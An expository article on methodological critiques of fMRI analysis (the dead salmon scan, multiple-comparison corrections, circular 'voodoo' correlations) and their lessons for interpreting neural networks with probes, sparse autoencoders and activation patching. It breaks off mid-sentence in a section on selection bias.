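# Methodological critiques of brain imaging and the lessons for interpreting neural networks

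## How brain scans and neural networks are analysed

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, from outside the skull, by tracking blood oxygenation at tens of thousands of places at once. Between 2009 and 2016, three critiques changed how researchers analyse these scans. Each addressed a different error that needs its own remedy. The best known used a scan of a dead salmon to show the danger of running thousands of statistical tests without correcting for their number. The "voodoo correlations" critique addressed studies that picked out an effect and measured its size in the same data. The "cluster failure" critique addressed software that produced false positives far more often than the stated 5%.

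Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inputs, internal activity and weights. They often compare their work with neuroscience, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to neuroscience's mistakes. Which of those mistakes could recur in work on neural networks depends on what each kind of study measures and what researchers claim from the results.

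### From the scanner to the brain map

An fMRI scanner contains a strong magnet that aligns the hydrogen nuclei in the head. A radio pulse tips them out of alignment, and as they swing back they induce a current in a coil. A computer reconstructs an image from this current. Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, gives typical figures. One image of the whole brain takes about two seconds and has 64 × 64 × 30 = 122,880 voxels, which are blocks of about 3 × 3 × 5 mm, each with its own signal over time. An experiment produces between 100 and 2,000 such images per person, and at the time a study usually had 10 to 40 subjects.

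Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen weakens the magnetic signal. When nerve cells in a region become more active, blood flow to the region rises by more than the cells' use of oxygen, so the concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It starts to rise about two seconds after the activity begins and peaks five to eight seconds after the activity peaks. The signal is also hard to interpret. A drop may reflect inhibition of nerve cells, but *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* also cites work that links such drops to large increases in activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal can change in the opposite direction to the tissue's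 oxygen metabolism.

Much of what the scanner records is unrelated to the task. The scanner drifts, the subject's head moves, and heartbeat and breathing add rhythmic fluctuations. Before testing for effects, analysts shift and rotate the images to undo head movement, and warp each brain onto a standard template so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same structure in everyone. They usually also smooth the images, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, over a width of 4 to 12 mm. Smoothing can reduce random noise and hide leftover differences in anatomy, but it blurs the location of any effect.

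Almost any task engages most of the brain, since the subject has to see something and respond to it. Researchers therefore compare two tasks and call the difference a contrast. In an example from Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, a person in the scanner switches back and forth between reading words and looking at patterns that are not language. For each voxel the analyst then wants to know whether the signal differed between the two, and fits a regression to the voxel's readings:

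y = Xβ + ε

Here y is the list of readings over time. Each column of X is the signal expected from one task, calculated by delaying and spreading out the task's timetable to match the slow response of the blood. The vector β holds the unknown sizes of the responses, and ε is noise. The contrast is the β for reading minus the β for patterns, and dividing its estimate by its standard error gives a test statistic for that voxel. The analyst repeats this for every voxel separately, treating neighbouring voxels as independent. Lindquist describes this as a shortcut, used because a full model of the brain in space and time would take too much computation. He also warns that even a small error in the assumed shape of the response can reduce the test's power or raise the false positive rate above its stated level. He adds that the vast majority of studies at the time did not check how well the model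 fitted.

To draw a conclusion about people in general, the analyst then treats the subjects as a sample from a population and tests, at each voxel, whether their average contrast differs from zero. With 20 subjects, each test uses 20 numbers, however many images the scanner took. The result is a statistical map with one value per voxel. The analyst picks a threshold, colours the voxels that exceed it, and lays the colours over a detailed anatomical scan.

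*Social pain and social gain in the adolescent brain*, a study of how young people react to social evaluation, follows this procedure closely. The researchers modelled positive, neutral and negative feedback at every voxel and computed seven contrasts, including "positive minus negative" and the reverse. They computed the same seven contrasts for the participants' ratings of how they felt, ran a group analysis, and kept the voxels that passed a threshold of 0.05 after correcting for testing the whole brain.

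### The statistical terms

The null hypothesis (the null) is the assumption that the effect researchers are looking for is absent. For a voxel in the reading experiment, the null is that its average signal is the same in both tasks. A p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads nine or more times with probability 11/1,024, so someone who suspected a bias towards heads and saw nine heads would report p ≈ 0.011. Researchers commonly call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null is true, which also depends on how plausible the effect was before the experiment.

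A single test at a threshold of 0.05 has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. Researchers commonly measure errors across a set of tests in two ways. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. At a rate of 5%, a map with 200 significant voxels would contain about 10 false ones on average. As Lindquist explains, any procedure that controls the familywise error rate also controls the false discovery rate. The two rates are equal when no voxel has a real effect.

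Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. At 80% power, about 80 out of 100 studies of a real effect would find it. Power falls as the significance threshold gets stricter, which gives researchers a reason to look for less strict corrections. One popular approach tests connected groups of voxels instead of single voxels.

### From recorded activity to an explanation

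An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A network contains many neurons, and training adjusts their weights. In a large language model, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the last step converts them into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations.

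An interpretability study usually begins by running many inputs through the network and storing the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran 500 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and recorded activations in the twelfth of its 26 layers. Researchers then look for structure in the recordings, and their choice of tool limits what they can conclude. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several easily confused claims about whether information is present, whether the network uses it, whether a component has a causal effect on behaviour, what that component does, and how the components work together.

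The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about sentiment, a researcher could label film reviews as positive or negative and train a probe to predict the labels from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on reviews that were not in its training set, the information is present. A linear probe also identifies a direction in activation space that corresponds to the property. Neuroscientists do much the same with scans, training a classifier to tell brain states apart and testing it on new data.

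A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In the multi-laboratory review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They recommend treating probe results as hypotheses to test by other means. Brain decoding has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could read the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

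Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each item in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is called a latent, and has a fixed direction d and a strength z that varies by input and is usually zero. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most latents switched off. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions, which would require a dictionary larger than the layer. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs for Gemma 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension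 of the layer, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

The latents come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a label such as "legal terminology". Sharkey and colleagues again regard the label as a hypothesis. An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. On its own, an SAE supports a claim about presence, namely that some recurring pattern in the activity accompanies a concept.

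An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it affected the output. Many versions use the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that part changed very slightly. On a photograph, the scores form a heat map, and the claim is that the highlighted region mattered to the network's decision. Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they can poorly predict what would happen if the region were substantially different.

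In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and records how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If moving one component's activations from the Italian run into the French run shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two answers. The experiment cannot locate the components responsible for what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

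Removing a component from a neural network does not establish what the component does. When researchers remove an attention head, a unit that carries information between tokens, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss. The measured effect therefore mixes the head's contribution with the network's response to the damage. Hu and colleagues compare this with research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once because the sudden intervention upsets circuits downstream, yet finches with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

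The most ambitious claims concern circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour. In one well-known example, a set of attention heads identifies the indirect object of a clause. To find a circuit, researchers choose a task and a set of inputs, treat the network as a graph of connected components, and use patching, or an approximation to it, to discard the parts that make no difference. They then guess what each remaining part does and test the guesses with further experiments. Finally, they check whether the circuit behaves like the full network on the task, whether it contains anything unnecessary, and whether anything important lies outside it. A circuit that passed all three checks would support a claim about mechanism, but Sharkey and colleagues report that existing circuits often match the full network poorly.

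Methods for analysing neural networks are still changing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using a method it calls natural language autoencoders.

### What the two kinds of study share, and how they differ

Both fields turned to internal activity because many explanations can fit the same behaviour, and internal measurements seemed likely to narrow them down. Both ended up measuring far more units than they had hypotheses. A whole-brain analysis can involve 100,000 tests for one question about reading. An SAE for Meta's language model Llama-3-8B had 131,072 latents, any of which might match a concept of interest by chance.

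Researchers in both fields also have a lot of freedom in how they analyse their data. Vul and colleagues had to email researchers to ask how they had calculated the correlations in 55 fMRI papers, because the analyses varied so much and the methods sections were so brief. In circuit research, according to Sharkey and colleagues, papers usually present only the final description, not the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it. Hu and colleagues add that the result of activation patching can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use to measure the effect.

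Coloured patches on an image of a brain and a heat map on a photograph both make a statistical result look like a direct observation. Hu and colleagues warn that attribution maps can be compelling but only weakly connected to the computation they are supposed to explain.

Brains and neural networks differ most in how much access researchers have to them. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who says he knows little about neuroscience, listed the advantages of working on networks in an essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without recording noise, and return later to the same neurons, which have not changed. They can also inspect all the connections and their weights. Researchers in different places can study the identical network, so Olah and his collaborators all know one particular unit in an image classifier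 as a car detector. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it, and nobody else's subject has the same one. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that brains also vary from one trial to the next even when the experiment is identical, whereas an experimenter can decide how much randomness to allow in a network.

Neural networks are also easier to intervene on than brains. In an fMRI study, researchers can randomise the task, but they only observe the brain's response, and Lindquist cautions that this makes it hard to say whether one region drives another. Neuroscientists can silence or stimulate cells, mostly in animals, but networks allow a much wider range of interventions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists swapping one token's activity for another's, steering activity towards a desired outcome, and deleting or exchanging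 whole layers. It also suggests a possible disadvantage of networks, that they may store information in a denser and more tangled form than brains do. These methods require access to the model itself, and outsiders may be unable to examine a network's internal activity at all if a company offers it only through an online interface.

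## Testing thousands of locations at once: the dead salmon

An analyst who tests every voxel separately takes a small risk of a false positive at each one, and over a whole brain the small risks add up to near certainty. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose an analyst runs m independent tests, each with a significance threshold of α, and the null is true in all of them. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The familywise error rate is what remains:

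P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* calculates that, with α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75% for two tests and 40.13% for ten. Brain-imaging researchers usually set stricter thresholds, such as 0.001, but they also run far more tests. In a scan of 130,000 voxels, the probability that none passes by chance is 0.999¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10⁵⁷, and the expected number of false positives is 130,000 × 0.001 = 130. Many of those voxels lie outside the brain, but Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, count about 60,000 in the human brain, which still leaves 60 expected false positives. By the same arithmetic, about 131 of the 131,072 latents in the sparse autoencoder for Llama-3-8B would match an unrelated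 concept at p below 0.001.

Neighbouring voxels in a real scan have similar blood-oxygen signals, and smoothing makes them more similar, so the voxels are not independent. The expected number of false positives is still 130, because expected values add whether or not the quantities are related, but correlation changes how the false positives are distributed. If all 130,000 voxels carried an identical signal, 999 scans out of 1,000 would contain no false positives and the remaining one would contain 130,000. In real scans, false positives come in clumps, so the chance of getting at least one is lower than the formula gives, though with so many voxels at least one is still almost certain.

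### The salmon experiment

According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Craig Bennett scanned the salmon in 2005 as part of a project at Dartmouth College to develop scanning protocols. He and his colleagues had already scanned a pumpkin and a dead bird. Bennett bought the Atlantic salmon at a market and put it in the scanner an hour later. In 2008, while helping George Wolford prepare a talk on multiple comparisons, he ran the old data through his usual software to look for active voxels. Bennett, Wolford, Abigail Baird and Michael Miller presented the result as a poster at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009. Bennett recalled that nearly everyone who reviewed the submission thought it was a prank.

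The salmon was about 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling. In the 2010 article, they describe 12 blocks of four photographs, with each block lasting ten seconds and followed by 12 seconds of rest. A 1.5-tesla scanner recorded 140 images of the fish in 5.8 minutes. The poster differs slightly, listing 15 photographs shown for ten seconds each and a 5.5-minute scan.

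Most of the analysis was conventional. The researchers realigned the images, smoothed them over a width of 8 mm and fitted the usual regression at each voxel. They did not warp the brain onto a standard template, because none existed for salmon. They then looked for voxels with a higher signal during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its test statistic exceeded 3.15, equivalent to an uncorrected p below 0.001, and if it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels.

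The poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports 16 significant voxels out of 8,064 searched. An 81 mm³ cluster lay inside the brain cavity, and the article mentions a smaller one in the spinal column. Bennett had expected some false positives, but he wrote in a blog post that their position astonished him because three significant voxels sat together on the midline of the brain. The post is quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*.

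The researchers then repeated the analysis with two corrections, one limiting the familywise error rate to 5% and the other limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. No voxel was significant under either correction, even when they relaxed both limits to 25%.

At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests would produce about eight false positives on average. Sixteen is twice that, but an excess of this size is unremarkable when false positives clump together. The poster also shows that the noise was uneven: the most variable voxels lay in groups near areas of strong signal. The researchers did not correct for autocorrelation, the tendency of successive readings from a voxel to resemble each other, and this may also have contributed. Ignoring autocorrelation can make a chance fluctuation look more reliable than it is. Their article describes it as a separate problem with its own corrections.

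The salmon scan produced false positives even with a requirement of at least three neighbouring voxels. Many researchers who reported uncorrected results relied on a similar rule, usually with a larger minimum, reasoning that real activity spreads over several voxels while noise is scattered. However, smoothed noise also forms clusters, and their size depends on the dataset. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, trace one popular rule, p below 0.001 with at least ten voxels, to simulations from 1995 that covered only two-dimensional slices. They cite one group that calculated that ten voxels would hold the familywise error rate at 5% in their data, and another that needed 81.

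### How the corrections work

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the familywise error rate at 5% over 130,000 voxels, the analyst tests each one at 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. This works because the probability of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the probabilities for each test, which is 5% here whether or not the tests are independent. But if neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated, the true error rate falls well below 5%, so the threshold is stricter than necessary and the analyst misses real effects.

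Random field theory takes the smoothness of the image into account. MRC CBU's *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, a 1999 tutorial by Matthew Brett, starts with an image of 128 × 128 = 16,384 independent random numbers. The Bonferroni threshold for this image is Z = 4.52, or 4.52 standard deviations above the mean. Brett then divides the image into 8 × 8 blocks and replaces each number with the average of its block. The image still has 16,384 values, but only 256 of them are independent, and after rescaling the correct threshold is 3.55.

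Ordinary smoothing is harder to correct for because the averaged neighbourhoods overlap, so the analyst cannot count the independent values. Random field theory instead gives the expected number of separate blobs that would rise above a given threshold in pure noise. For an image smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels, it predicts 2.8 blobs above Z = 2.75, 0.3 above 3.5 and 0.06 above 4. When the expected number is far below one, it nearly equals the probability of seeing any blob. The analyst therefore picks the threshold where the expected number is 0.05, here Z = 4.06. This threshold is more lenient than Bonferroni for 16,384 tests but stricter than Bonferroni for 256.

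A permutation test makes fewer assumptions about the noise. The analyst shuffles the condition labels many times, records the highest test statistic in the map from each shuffle, and sets the threshold at a value that only 5% of those maxima exceed. *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Hayasaka, 2003) found that this improved substantially on random field theory when images were not very smooth and there were few degrees of freedom, as in small studies.

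All these methods control the familywise error rate. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed instead to control the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. If an analyst runs m tests and accepts every result with a p-value up to some cutoff p, at most mp false positives are expected. If i results pass, the false share is then roughly mp/i at most. To keep this bound at or below a chosen rate q, p must be no greater than iq/m. So the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

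Benjamini and Hochberg apply this to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial compared 15 outcomes such as deaths and bleeding, and nine of them had p-values below 0.05. With q = 0.05, each limit is the rank times 0.05/15. These are the six smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
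| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |

The other nine p-values also exceed their limits. Bonferroni accepts three results, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also accepts the fourth, a reduction in deaths. It accepts every result up to the last p-value that is under its limit, so it can accept a result that misses its own limit if one further down the list passes.

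Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false, for independent tests. It allows more false positives when there are many real effects, because a few false positives then make up a small share of the total. In a dead fish every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of getting at least one false positive.

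### How many papers the salmon was about

Researchers already knew about the problem and how to correct for it. A year before the poster, Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) had told authors in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* to "always describe and account for the multiple testing problem", and every major software package offered corrections. Bennett told Live Science that he wanted to persuade "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to use these corrections.

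He and his co-authors estimated the size of that minority from fMRI papers published in 2008. They counted the papers that corrected for multiple comparisons, and subtracting those from the total gives the figures below.

| Journal | Papers examined | Without correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroImage* | 260 | 67 | 25.8% |
| *Cerebral Cortex* | 80 | 26 | 32.5% |
| *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
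| *Human Brain Mapping* | 57 | 14 | 24.6% |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 68 | 26 | 38.2% |
| All five | 490 | 143 | 29.2% |

Uncorrected results were much more common at conferences. In one poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not corrected their results. The article also mentions researchers who corrected only some contrasts, depending on how the results came out, a practice these counts could miss.

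The share may have been higher in some research areas. In studies of how language recovers after a stroke, *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* judged that most voxel-by-voxel analyses lacked an appropriate correction. However, it used stricter criteria, under which some methods of correcting by cluster size were also inadequate.

Publishing results without correcting for multiple comparisons then became less common. When the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012, its researchers put the share of uncorrected studies at 10%, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*. A later estimate for studies published in 2017 was as low as 4.4%. The salmon study may have contributed to the decline, but journals and reviewers were also becoming stricter, and nobody has separated the two effects.

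The salmon scan shows only that a common uncorrected threshold can produce a plausible-looking cluster in a subject with no brain activity. Researchers need calculations or simulations, not one scan, to determine how often this happens. Bennett, Wolford and Miller acknowledge that the scan applies only to the analysis of a single subject, whereas most fMRI studies draw conclusions from groups. Group analyses also run one test per voxel, so they have the same multiple-comparisons problem, but the salmon scan does not demonstrate it. The result does not cast doubt on the roughly 70% of papers that corrected for multiple comparisons. It also does not concern circular selection, the separate error of choosing voxels by an effect and then measuring that effect in the same data.

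### The cost of correcting

Correction can miss real activity, which a dead salmon also cannot show because it has none. Bennett, Wolford and Miller illustrate the problem with a simulated image of 100 × 100 pixels, containing noise everywhere and a signal in a central square of 50 × 50. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 detected 80% of the signal, or about 2,000 of the 2,500 pixels. It would also produce false positives in about 375 of the 7,500 pixels that contained only noise. Bonferroni correction removed all the false positives but detected just 16% of the signal, or about 400 pixels. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure detected 54% of the signal, and 4.9% of its discoveries were false.

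In the same issue, Lieberman and Cunningham argued that the field had become too worried about false positives. Yeung (2024) summarises their case in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*. They thought replications and meta-analyses would eventually weed out false positives, but unpublished effects could not be combined across studies and would stay hidden. A strict threshold also favours large effects over small ones that may matter just as much. They recommended an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum of 10 or 20 voxels, which their simulations suggested was comparable to a false discovery rate of 5%.

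Bennett, Wolford and Miller believed that false positives are harder to correct than missed effects. A later study can find an effect that an earlier one missed, but a researcher who fails to replicate a published finding will struggle to publish the failure. As an example, they describe a study Miller ran as a graduate student, comparing brain activity for true and false memories. None of his results survived correction, and he never released the study. Another group published uncorrected results from a similar experiment in a major journal, and researchers later reported different patterns that proved hard to replicate. The story illustrates how publication can favour the less careful analysis, though it does not prove that the published effects were false. They also cite a reanalysis in which 3 of 11 imaging studies had no significant voxels after familywise correction. Those studies may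 have found only noise, or they may have been too small to detect real effects under a strict threshold.

Lieberman and Cunningham were right that strict correction hides real effects, but their fixed threshold is harder to defend. The false discovery rate depends on how many real effects the data contain. When there are none, it equals the familywise error rate. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations of pure noise in which a threshold of 0.005 with ten voxels produced a significant cluster almost every time. The threshold could therefore correspond to a 5% false discovery rate only in data with plenty of real activity. Yeung cites later simulations in which a stricter threshold, 0.001 with ten voxels, had a 60% to 90% chance of producing at least one false positive in most common software.

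Researchers also applied the recommendation loosely. Yeung found 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited Lieberman and Cunningham, and 152 of them did so to justify a threshold. Only 30 of the 152 used one of the two recommended thresholds, and none of those 30 also matched the voxel size and smoothing in the original simulations.

Bennett, Wolford and Miller suggest that researchers who worry about missing effects could correct to an error rate of 10% or more instead of 5%, as long as they report it. They would even accept an uncorrected map alongside the corrected values. More recent work supports part of the complaint about lost power. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* found that controlling the false discovery rate detected substantially more real effects than controlling the familywise error rate, and criticised researchers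 for paying little attention to the effects they miss. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* traces the preference for avoiding false positives to the statistician R. A. Fisher in the 1920s, when people calculated by hand and mostly tested a few hypotheses on small datasets.

The choice of threshold would matter less if researchers published the whole map. Poldrack and colleagues recommended sharing maps with no threshold applied, which lets meta-analysts combine effects too weak to be significant in any one study. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Go Figure* that the images in papers also show the whole map, with significant regions in full colour and the rest fading as the evidence gets weaker. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a blank area for an inactive one.

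### How the story changed in the retelling

Some people cite the salmon as evidence that fMRI does not work. The article's only figure probably encourages this reading, because it shows the coloured voxels from the uncorrected analysis but not the empty corrected maps. Scientific American objected to the reading in 2012, pointing out that the study was an argument for correcting the statistics.

Retellings also often present the uncorrected analysis as normal. In their 2025 paper on AI interpretability, Méloux and colleagues correctly blame the result on a failure to correct for multiple comparisons, but attribute it to "standard analyses of the time". By the salmon researchers' count, about 70% of published papers did correct. The salmon researchers may have encouraged the mistake by calling p below 0.001 a "standard" threshold on their poster, and most of the other steps in their analysis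 were standard. Méloux and colleagues also write that the analysis found brain regions predictive of social emotions. It compared photographs with rest, so it could not have distinguished one emotion from another even in a living subject.

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Many of these errors have nothing to do with the number of tests. Their opening example repeats the error in the salmon scan, because it searches the activity of a randomly initialised language model for correlations with sentiment and leaves the p-values uncorrected. They call this the easy case because a multiple-comparisons correction removes the spurious result. In the harder cases, the effects are large enough compared with chance that they would survive correction, but a network with random weights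 also produces them.

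## Selecting and measuring with the same data: the "voodoo correlations"

Researchers can correct properly for every test in a whole-brain analysis and still publish a badly exaggerated result. Correction limits how often they report an effect where there is none. Many studies also report how strong the effect is, and this estimate tends to be too high if researchers measure it in the same data they used to select the voxels. This error is known as circular selection or double dipping. Vul and colleagues, whose 2009 article made it famous, called it the nonindependence error.

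The article grew out of a talk that Edward Vul and Hal Pashler heard in 2005. As Vul and Pashler (2012) recall in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, the speaker said that activity in one small brain region accounted for most of the variation in how fast people walked out of the experiment several hours later. They doubted that anyone could predict walking speed so well, and later found similar claims in print. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams had scanned 13 people and reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, and the distress people felt at being left out of a game. Sander and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a region at the back of the brain to angry speech. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts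 for, so 0.96 means 92%. Scans and questionnaires seemed too unreliable for such high correlations to be likely.

Vul and Pashler first suspected that researchers were searching thousands of voxels and reporting chance correlations, but most of the papers mentioned a correction for multiple comparisons. A dispute about face recognition suggested another explanation. Grill-Spector and colleagues had reported that individual voxels in face-selective regions had stable preferences for different kinds of picture. Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels in the nasal cavity and found similar preferences, because the method selected voxels and measured their preferences with the same data.

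### Why correction does not fix the size

The correlation measured at a voxel combines the true correlation with noise. Noise raises the measured value at some voxels and lowers it at others, and these errors roughly cancel over the whole brain. They do not cancel among the voxels that pass a threshold, because a voxel is more likely to pass if noise has raised its value.

Suppose the true effect is 2 units at every voxel in a region, and noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher keeps the voxels that pass a one-sided test and averages their measured effects:

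| Threshold | Lowest value that passes | Voxels that pass | Their average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 1.64 | 64% | 2.6 |
| p < 0.001, uncorrected | 3.09 | 14% | 3.6 |
| p < 0.05, Bonferroni for 100,000 tests | 4.89 | 0.2% | 5.2 |

The effect is real at every voxel here, so there are no false positives. The average is still too high at every threshold, and the error is largest at the strictest one. Vul and Pashler call this a bitter irony, because the more carefully researchers guard against false positives, the more they overestimate the effects that remain.

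The overestimate remains even when researchers require a cluster of neighbouring voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated a smoothed image in which a quarter of the pixels carried a real signal, and searched it for blocks of 5 × 5 pixels that all exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, false alarms became rarer but the overestimate grew. It would disappear only if the test had enough power to detect nearly all of the real signal.

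Circular selection is therefore a separate error from the one in the salmon scan, but the two can occur together. If researchers select voxels without a proper correction and then measure the effect in those voxels with the same data, they may report a large effect where none exists. Vul and Pashler thought this combination was relatively uncommon.

### The survey

To find out how researchers had arrived at the high correlations, Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI papers using terms such as "jealousy", "altruism" and "grief". They kept 55 papers, which contained 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait across people. They then emailed the researchers to ask whether each correlation came from one voxel or an average of several, how the voxels had been chosen, and whether the same data had been used to choose the voxels and measure the correlation.

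They received answers about 53 papers. The researchers had reported the correlation at a single peak voxel in 23 papers and had averaged several voxels in the other 30. In seven of those 30, the researchers had chosen the voxels by anatomy alone, which does not bias the result. But in 28 of the 53 papers, the researchers had chosen voxels because their activity correlated with the behavioural score, and then reported the correlation from the same data.

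In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) counted 78 correlations above 0.74, the highest value they would have expected even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Of these, 66 came from circular analyses.

The survey was not a complete or random sample of the field, and Vul and colleagues thought it might over-represent prominent journals. They also had no evidence that the error was more common in research on emotion and personality than elsewhere, since they had only looked there. Lieberman disputed the classification, saying that nearly all the criticised researchers he contacted denied using the method described. Vul and colleagues invited corrections from anyone they had misclassified, and by the time of their reply they had found no misclassified paper.

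### What selection can make out of noise

Vul and colleagues used a simulation to show how the procedure can produce a strong correlation where none exists. They generated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. Every subject had a random behavioural score and random activity at every voxel, so the true correlation was always zero.

They first correlated the scores with each voxel separately. With only ten people, chance spread the correlations across almost the whole range from −1 to 1. They then kept the voxels with a positive correlation and p below 0.01. In a one-sided test with ten people, a correlation must be at least about 0.72 to pass, and about 100 of 10,000 noise voxels will pass.

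Finally, they averaged the activity of the surviving voxels in each subject and correlated the average with the scores, and the correlation was very high. Averaging strengthens the illusion because the noise that happens to follow the scores is common to all the surviving voxels and remains in the average, while the rest of the noise differs between voxels and largely cancels. A scatterplot of the result shows points close to a line, with no outliers. Researchers often publish such plots to reassure readers that a few unusual people did not produce the correlation, but here the plot came from pure noise.

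The simulation's threshold was not corrected for its 10,000 tests, and it included fewer people than most of the surveyed studies. It therefore cannot show that the published correlations were noise. Vul and colleagues later acknowledged that the simulation may have encouraged readers to think they were claiming this.

They also gave an example from outside neuroscience, using real data. They offered to sell, for $50, a list of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska. An investor could supposedly buy the stocks on mornings when the temperature fell and sell when it rose. To compile the list, they had correlated the station's readings with 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days in late 2008, kept those above a high threshold, and averaged their correlations. With so many securities and so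 few days, some were bound to correlate strongly with the temperature by chance. The reported correlation is correct for those ten days but gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

Selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. Takahashi and colleagues (2006) scanned men and women and asked how jealous they felt about emotional infidelity. They reported these correlations between jealousy and brain activity:

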